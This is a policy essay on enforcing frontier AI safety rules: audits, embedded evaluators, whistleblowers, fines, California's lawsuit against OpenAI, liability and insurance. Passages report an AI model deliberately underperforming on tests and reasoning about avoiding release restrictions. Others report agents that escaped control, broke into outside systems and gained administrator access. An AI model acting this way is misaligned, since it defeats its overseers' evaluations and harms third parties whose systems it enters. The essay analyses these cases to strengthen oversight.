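A published framework helps a regulator only if the regulator and the developer can agree on what it requires. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53, which had taken effect five weeks before the release.

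The dispute concerned safeguards that stop a misaligned model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that the High rating made these safeguards mandatory and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only if a model also has long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that this model lacked it.

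In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it didn't look ambiguous to him. An outside commentary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, supports each side a little. Like the Midas Project later, it interpreted a High cybersecurity rating as triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but it added the word "probably". OpenAI therefore had ten months to resolve a doubt that at least one careful reader had noticed.

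OpenAI's position is weak even on its own reading. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its internal experts. It also handled uncertainty inconsistently, treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, but skipping the safeguards because it lacked evidence of long-range autonomy. And it conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate if the safeguards had applied.

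The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no authority appears to have ruled on the complaint since. To win, the state would have to prove what the clause meant when OpenAI published it, and that the model had an ability nobody could measure properly. It would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework is binding, since OpenAI has a separate document for complying with SB 53.

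Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little. If ambiguity is a defense, a company can avoid even those few requirements by writing its safety framework vaguely. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. Legislators could apply the same principle to safety frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

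### Who pays the auditor

An auditor can ask for Halden's shift rosters and see at once that the night shift is gone. But if Halden chose the auditor and can replace it next year, the auditor has a reason not to ask for them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect of changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' pollution and report to the state regulator. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, about half, chosen at random, kept this system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year these auditors earned more for accurate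 readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the difference didn't come simply from hiring better people.

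Plants under the reformed system also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Honest reports changed behavior because the regulator was prepared to act on them. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations.

Suppose Halden's auditor always finds the cancelled shift but conceals it three times in four, and that an honest report always leads to a fine. Halden then has a one-in-four chance of paying, so the fine must again be about $2.7 billion. If the auditor conceals 80% fewer breaches, the chance of paying rises to 85% and a fine of about $785 million is enough.

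The experiment changed several things at once, so Illinois and others can't learn from it which reform to copy first. Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety, because a second inspector can repeat the measurement at the same chimney.

### Products that pass the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests that laboratories had carried out properly. The company sold about 11 million cars with software that could detect an emissions test, partly from the lack of steering wheel movement. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

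Researchers at West Virginia University exposed excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars in 2014 by testing them on the road, with funding from a small non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

An AI model can behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. It found low rates of deception overall, but the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. An auditor who relied on those answers would underestimate the model's abilities, even if Halden had been honest.

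Even honest tests of cooperative models have limits. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research as saying that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Examining what models do in ordinary use inside the company, like measuring a car on the road, requires much more access than a laboratory test.

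### What the audit laws would change

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first American law to require outside safety auditors. The law prevents the crudest conflicts of interest by banning financial stakes and fees that depend on the audit's results. But most of the auditors in Gujarat needed no stake in the plants to misreport their pollution, because they already depended on the plants for business. Illinois leaves that incentive in place by letting developers pick their auditors. Before the audits start in 2028, the state could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a fund that all large developers contribute to, and have a second auditor repeat some of the work.

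California legislators considered two other designs in 2025. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This protection would give developers a strong reason to take part. But if several bodies compete for developers' fees, they have the same incentive to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors, and a lenient certificate would also weaken victims' claims. AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help drive out the worst auditors, but companies would still choose who audits them. Neither bill became law that year.

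All of these plans need auditors, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organizations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Random assignment is also less useful when the pool has only five auditors and all of them hope to work with every developer. A public fund would help new auditors get started, and public standards would let a second auditor check the first one's results.

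### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could read internal messages and talk to staff, so they might notice a cancelled night shift without knowing to ask about it.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. They are right, although some of them may also want the work. If Accenture embarrassed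 Anthropic, it could lose far more than an audit fee. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would be much better. METR is separately investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models got into outside organizations' systems.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out their terms:

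| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run; the scope of a broader check on monitoring is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
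| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they may speak to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which matters most for enforcement. METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example, but its assignment doesn't include this. The agreements are pilots, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, so access may grow.

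Apollo's terms for publication are better than they first appear. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

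### Employees who speak up

An employee may know things that no document records, such as a manager's decision to carry on after seeing a warning. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* notes that SB 53 protects employees if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Halden can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

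Halden's reviewers would probably qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. A salesperson who overheard that the night shift was gone might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may safely tell.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thezvi wrote. Companies have legitimate secrets, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would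 weaken embedded evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

Equity can also discourage employees from reporting violations. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it, under terms that threatened equity they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Legal protection against dismissal does little for employees whose disclosures could wipe out the value of their shares, so some will stay quiet however strong that protection is. The SEC addresses this by paying whistleblowers a percentage of large fines, but SB 53 offers no such reward.

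### Officials who can understand the evidence

Officials have to judge every report, audit and tip they receive. California sends its incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Any government will find it hard to compete for AI researchers. The top salary on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Agencies can offer public service and access to several companies' models, but many candidates will expect to work for a developer later.

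The testing of GPT-5.3-Codex suggests how much skilled staff matter. OpenAI had outside testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. The testers found six complete ones in 1,375 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. The comparison is rough because the institute's method needed repeated attempts and the two groups worked under different conditions. But OpenAI also observed that skilled groups found jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and found none.

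Fees from developers could pay for such people, as brokers' fees pay for FINRA's staff. An agency would also need the legal power to get them access to models. The UK institute has no legal power to demand a model, and it was able to test this one because OpenAI gave it early access.

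## Penalties, lawsuits and insurance

Suppose an inspector proves that Halden cancelled its reviewers' night shift. Whether Halden restores the shift now depends on what the authorities can do. Under the American state laws, they can impose fines that a frontier developer would hardly notice. The EU can impose much larger fines and also take a model off the market.

### The fines in the four laws

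Halden earns $40 billion a year, so the maximum fines would affect it as follows.

| Law | Maximum fine | Most that Halden could pay for a first violation |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
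| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.2 billion |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the size of the penalty on the severity of the violation. It covers large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a forbidden misleading statement, fail to report an incident or fail to follow their own framework. The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

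California and New York both reduced the maximum fines in their bills. SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's legislature passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, and the version Governor Hochul negotiated cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would instead have tied fines for the most serious violations to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. A court could have imposed a fine of up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for a repeat. If Halden's training run cost $5 billion, the first fine could have reached $500 million. Such a fine grows with the size of the model, whereas a fixed fine matters less to a company as its revenue grows.

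### How likely a fine has to be

To deter Halden, the expected penalty has to exceed its gain. If a model adds 10% to revenue, releasing it one month early is worth $333 million to Halden. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter that even if it were certain, because Halden would still keep $332 million. California's original $10 million fine wouldn't have deterred it either.

The EU's maximum fine of $1.2 billion deters Halden if the chance of paying it is above about 28%. The necessary chance changes with the gain:

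| What Halden gains by weakening the safeguard | Chance of a $1.2 billion fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| One month, model adds 3% to revenue: $100 million | 8% |
| One month, model adds 10%: $333 million | 28% |
| Two months, model adds 10%: $667 million | 56% |
| One month, model adds 25%: $833 million | 69% |

These figures assume the maximum fine, but Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and to keep the fine proportionate. If Halden expected a fine of 1% of turnover, the chance of being fined would have to exceed 83% for the expected fine to outweigh a gain of $333 million. Delay also weakens the deterrent. The Commission took two years to fine the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms. If Halden can earn 15% a year on its money, a two-year wait raises the necessary chance of the maximum fine from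 28% to 37%.

The EU limit also depends on revenue in the preceding financial year, which can be far out of date for an AI company. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, so 3% would be about $138 million. Between July and September 2026, the company took in that much revenue every 18 hours. If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, a later decision against a growing company could lead to a much larger fine.

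### Repeated violations, court orders and market access

SB 53's penalty section has no rule for counting violations. If a court counted each cancelled night shift as a separate violation, a month of cancelled shifts could cost Halden $30 million in California, or $88 million under the Illinois scale. Halden would still gain far more than it paid, since a month's lead is worth about $11 million a day. Even the maximum penalty under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, $1 million per violation per day, would offset only a tenth of that unless each day involved many violations.

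The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but if that violation leads to an order, the FTC can seek penalties when the company breaks it. In 2012, Facebook accepted an order that gave the FTC a specific privacy promise to enforce. Seven years later, in 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the order, about 9% of its revenue the year before.

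A court order can also protect a safeguard directly. If a judge forbids Halden from testing its agents without human reviewers, Halden can't lawfully profit from dismissing the reviewers. If it disobeys, the judge can keep raising the fines until it complies. If the judge also delayed the release by a month, Halden would lose the same $333 million it had hoped to gain.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If European customers provide a fifth of Halden's revenue, losing them all would cost it $667 million a month, so two months of lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine.

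Italy's data protection authority gave an early demonstration of this power in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Those changes were cheap, so the episode is weak evidence that a developer would accept an expensive safeguard to return to a market. The Commission may also hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of European companies use every day.

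### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The defendants are the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The state makes two legal claims:

- OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission.
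- OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted protections from experimental models while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control. It says the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used software code and foreign government databases containing health information, and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical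 systems.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it acknowledged to investigators. OpenAI will have trouble disputing the larger number because it supplied that number itself. But, as IBTimes UK pointed out, a loss of control isn't necessarily a cyberattack, and nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

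The complaint also concerns access to evidence. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI has since provided little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI said in October that it would provide information about the Hugging Face incident and its response, and after the lawsuit it said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

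If the state's account is right, OpenAI gained six weeks by answering slowly. A developer can lower its chance of a sanction this way, so a law needs a penalty for withholding evidence as well as for the original violation. In the EU, Article 101 allows the same 3% fine for refusing a request for information or giving misleading answers. California can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and now that it has sued, it can also demand documents and sworn testimony.

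OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have indeed disclosed such incidents of their own. Those incidents don't excuse OpenAI if the allegations are true, but they are a reason for the state to investigate other developers too, because a penalty on only one of several rivals gives the rest an advantage.

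Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The case is at an early stage, and no court is known to have ruled on any of the allegations.

### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's cover page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Associated Press and Xinhua reports and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) don't mention an SB 53 claim either. SB 53 could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which lets the state use a violation of another statute to support its claim.

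One reason to avoid SB 53 is that its reporting duty apparently didn't apply. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But SB 53 also penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI's two separate safety documents would make a framework violation harder to prove.

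The available remedies are probably a better explanation. SB 53's penalty section allows fines of up to $1 million, while the older laws let the state ask a judge to change how OpenAI tests its models. General laws are also safer from preemption, since even the White House's March proposal would have spared them. Bonta's office had earlier told companies, in the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*, that existing law already applied to their AI systems.

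*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policies. On that view, small fines matter less, because the state can use what it learns to write stronger rules or sue under other laws. But the state has to receive that evidence first, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

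A deception claim under the older laws depends on what a company has told people, so a developer that promised nothing about its testing would be harder to sue. SB 53 helps because prosecutors can compare a developer's published framework with its conduct.

Nuisance law is less predictable. California cities and counties used it against former makers of lead paint in a case that began in 2000. They won a $1.15 billion judgment, an appeals court narrowed it, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of a lawful product.

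California's claim against OpenAI is closer to a traditional nuisance than either of those cases, because it concerns something that escaped from the company's own premises. The state's case is weaker on the harm so far, since Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI can argue that it has since fixed the problem, while the state will point to the other incidents as evidence of a continuing danger.

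### What the state could win

The state is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants responsible, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about five minutes.

However, courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, as the trial judge did in *People v. Johnson & Johnson*. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties in that case, which concerned misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but more than 240,000 violations survived the appeal. If a court counted OpenAI's safety statements this way, the penalty could become large enough to matter. At $2,500 each, about 133,000 violations would match the $333 million that Halden gains from a month's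 lead.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. This remedy, called disgorgement, can't by itself deter a company unless the company is certain to be caught. If Halden gains $333 million and has a one-in-four chance of having to return it, it still expects to keep $250 million. A fine on top of the disgorgement would have to exceed $1 billion to make the violation unprofitable. OpenAI may argue that it has no profits to give up, since it operates at a loss. The state would then have to show how much the company earned or saved through unsafe testing.

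The court orders could matter more than the money. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge would have to decide what counts as secure and check compliance for years while the technology changes. The court could appoint an expert monitor, who would have more authority than the embedded evaluators whose access OpenAI controls.

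### Other lawsuits and regulators

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults, according to the Associated Press. Their cases concern conversations with a released product, but some rely on the same kinds of law. Florida sued in June on grounds including consumer-protection and nuisance law, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

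The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, while the manager who dismissed the reviewers may still get a bonus for an early release. Personal liability would penalize that manager, but it could also make executives avoid written warnings that someone might later use against them.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November and asked the court to halt further AI development, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, an article in the Russian trade publication Sostav that cites MediaPost. A judge would probably be reluctant to stop an entire industry without a statute that calls for it.

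An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC can demand documents from all of them at once, which would answer OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. But the inquiry does not appear to have led to a case against a frontier developer. The FTC can also set aside its orders when policy changes, as it did in December 2025 with an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. A developer that expects an order to be set aside has less reason to fear one than Facebook did.

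The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August and appears not to have used it. Four months is too short to conclude that it won't, because the Commission has to give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it. A developer that fixes a problem during technical talks with the AI Office may never appear in the public record of enforcement.

### What enforcers stand to lose

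An authority that punishes a developer may hurt its own budget or economy. The Los Angeles Times reported that California attracted about 90% of American venture capital in 2026, much of it for AI. The state taxes capital gains as ordinary income, at a top rate of 13.3%, so it can collect up to $1.3 billion when its richest residents make $10 billion by selling AI shares. A lawsuit that lowered those share prices could therefore cost the state far more than it won in penalties.

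Bonta has faced this conflict before. In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company after it made commitments on safety and promised to stay in California. The promise protected the state's economy, but it may have made the later lawsuit easier by weakening any threat to leave. Bonta also doesn't write the state budget, and voters elect him separately from the governor. Suing an AI company may even help an attorney general's career, since most voters are worried about AI.

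The EU's main worry is trade. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. After it fined X €120 million that December, the US government threatened European service companies and barred a former EU commissioner from entering the country. American pressure didn't stop the Commission from imposing either fine. It is more likely to make the Commission delay cases or never open them, and outsiders can't count those cases.

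People who understand frontier AI move between developers and government. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third works at the California office that receives incident reports. Governments need such people, but a regulator who hopes to work for a developer has a personal reason to go easy on it. A waiting period before officials can join companies they regulated would reduce that temptation, but it would also make public jobs less attractive.

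### When a company can't pay for the harm

Private lawsuits don't depend on a regulator's willingness to act, but the Illinois and New York frontier AI laws expressly bar people from suing under them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's law lets employees sue over retaliation but reserves its civil penalties for the attorney general. People harmed by an AI system must therefore rely mostly on general liability law, which makes those who cause harm pay for it.

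Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the company was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, so Halden would have to pay even if it had followed standard industry practice. In a 2025 case cited in the National Law Review, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss all of a mother's claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. Her claims included negligence and strict liability. Courts have much less experience with agents that attack strangers' computers.

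Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose Halden has $30 billion in assets, and dismissing its reviewers raises the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected harm rises by $5 billion, but Halden can pay at most $30 billion, so its expected liability rises by only $300 million. Dismissing the reviewers lets Halden release a month earlier and gain $333 million, so it dismisses them, even though the expected harm to everyone else is 15 times its gain.

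OpenAI and Anthropic have more than $130 billion each, so they could pay more in damages than Halden. In this example, a company with $130 billion would keep the reviewers, because dismissing them would create an expected liability of $1.3 billion. But if dismissing them raised the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected liability would be $130 million and the company would dismiss them, even though the expected harm would still be $500 million. Liability is least effective against unlikely disasters whose damage exceeds what the company can pay.

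In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested making companies pay for such disasters in advance, through extra damages in cases of smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Suppose one of Halden's agents causes $10 million in damage, and one in every 1,000 such incidents would become the $500 billion disaster. Halden could pay $30 billion of that, leaving $470 billion unpaid, or $470 million for each of the 1,000 incidents. If courts added that $470 million to the damages every time, Halden would have a reason to prevent even the small incidents.

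Nobody can measure the one-in-1,000 probability well, and the result depends on it entirely. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss, while Halden would pay 47 times that loss. Courts are therefore unlikely to adopt the full version without a new law, and perhaps not even then. A smaller surcharge for near misses would still be better than the present arrangement, where a company pays little or nothing for a disaster it narrowly avoided.

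### When insurers improve safety

A legislature could also require developers to carry insurance, so that victims get paid even if a company has few assets. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect customers, require safeguards and charge careless companies more. But insurance also protects customers from the cost of their own mistakes, which can make them less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard.

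Evidence from petrol stations supports pricing insurance by risk. When Michigan ended a public fund that had paid for cleaning up leaks from underground fuel tanks, station owners had to buy private insurance, and those with riskier tanks paid more. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%.

The evidence from car insurance is less encouraging. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) estimated that deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. An insurer can check the age of a fuel tank, but it can't easily see whether someone is driving carefully. Halden's night shift would also be hard to observe, unless the insurer had the right to inspect the company without notice.

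A higher premium is also a weak deterrent if the policy covers too little. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new kinds of AI risk, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. If dismissing the reviewers raised the chance of a full payout on a $300 million policy by one percentage point, a well-informed insurer would raise the premium by about $3 million. Halden would accept that increase in return for a gain of $333 million. The policy would have to cover more than $33 billion for the increase to cancel the gain.

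Insurers may not want to sell coverage that large. They set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. One faulty model could also cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. Several large insurers asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Exclusion isn't necessarily bad for safety, since an uninsured developer bears its own losses until its money runs out, but it is bad for victims after that point.

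American nuclear operators share liability for accidents that exceed their private insurance. Each site buys about $500 million of cover, and the operators' common pool brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A pool of AI developers could be much bigger, and its members would have a financial reason to inspect each other. But the nuclear law also caps the operators' liability at the size of the pool. A similar cap for AI would make the judgment-proof problem part of the law, because no developer would have to pay for damage above the cap.

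### Paying for safeguards

Governments can also reward developers for keeping safeguards. Halden would have to prove that it kept the night shift to collect a reward, whereas a fine requires a prosecutor to prove that Halden cancelled it. A reward therefore moves the burden of producing evidence to the company, which has that evidence. It also works on a company with too few assets to pay a large fine.

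The simplest reward is a tax credit for spending on safety. If Halden's reviewers cost $50 million a year, a 20% credit would save Halden $10 million. That would pay for some extra security or research, but it is tiny compared with the cost of a month's delay. A company with large losses, such as OpenAI, would also gain little until it had taxable profits, unless the government paid the credit in cash. Companies would also have a reason to relabel other work as safety spending. Training an agent to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so taxpayers could end up paying for ordinary product development.

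Fully compensating five companies like Halden for a month's delay, at $333 million each, would cost about $1.7 billion, and some of the money would go to companies that would have waited anyway. Credits therefore suit safeguards that cost money but cause little delay, such as protecting model weights from theft.

Governments can offer more through their purchasing, without a new subsidy. Suppose they provide 5% of Halden's revenue, or $2 billion a year, and buy only from developers that pass an independent audit. If failing the audit cost Halden a year of these sales, a 17% chance of failing would outweigh a gain of $333 million, ignoring the cost of serving those customers. But the agreements that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025 were worth at most $200 million each, which is less than Halden gains in a month.

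Governments can also use their purchasing power to weaken safeguards. In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court over its treatment. A legislature that wants government purchasing to protect safeguards would have to put the audit requirement into law, so that a department in a hurry couldn't agree to drop it in negotiations.

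## Past proposals to limit AI capabilities

Unlike audits, fines and purchasing rules, a capability limit would stop Halden from training the most capable model it can afford. Scientists, executives and politicians have proposed such limits since 2000. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have imposed one on frontier developers.

### The recombinant DNA pause

People who want a pause in AI often cite one that biologists observed in 1974 and 1975. Researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that altered bacteria would spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, while other research in the field continued. The first kind gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second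 joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments. According to Berg's later account, researchers everywhere observed the pause. Any biologist could tell which experiments it covered, and most of the people able to do them knew each other. Many also relied on funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which in 1976 made its own version of the precautions a condition of its grants.

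Hardly anyone stood to lose money from the pause, because nobody was yet selling anything made with the technique. Stanford University applied for a patent on it during the pause. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, but the first drug made this way, human insulin, was approved in the United States only in 1982. Compliance slipped once researchers were competing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 one of the competing teams, in San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. It later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material.

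The biologists who paused some of their experiments for seven months before the Asilomar conference lost some publications. A pause of the same length would cost Halden $2.3 billion, at $333 million a month. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can agree on what to stop, but much weaker evidence that companies would stop if it cost them that much.

### From relinquishment to a six-month pause

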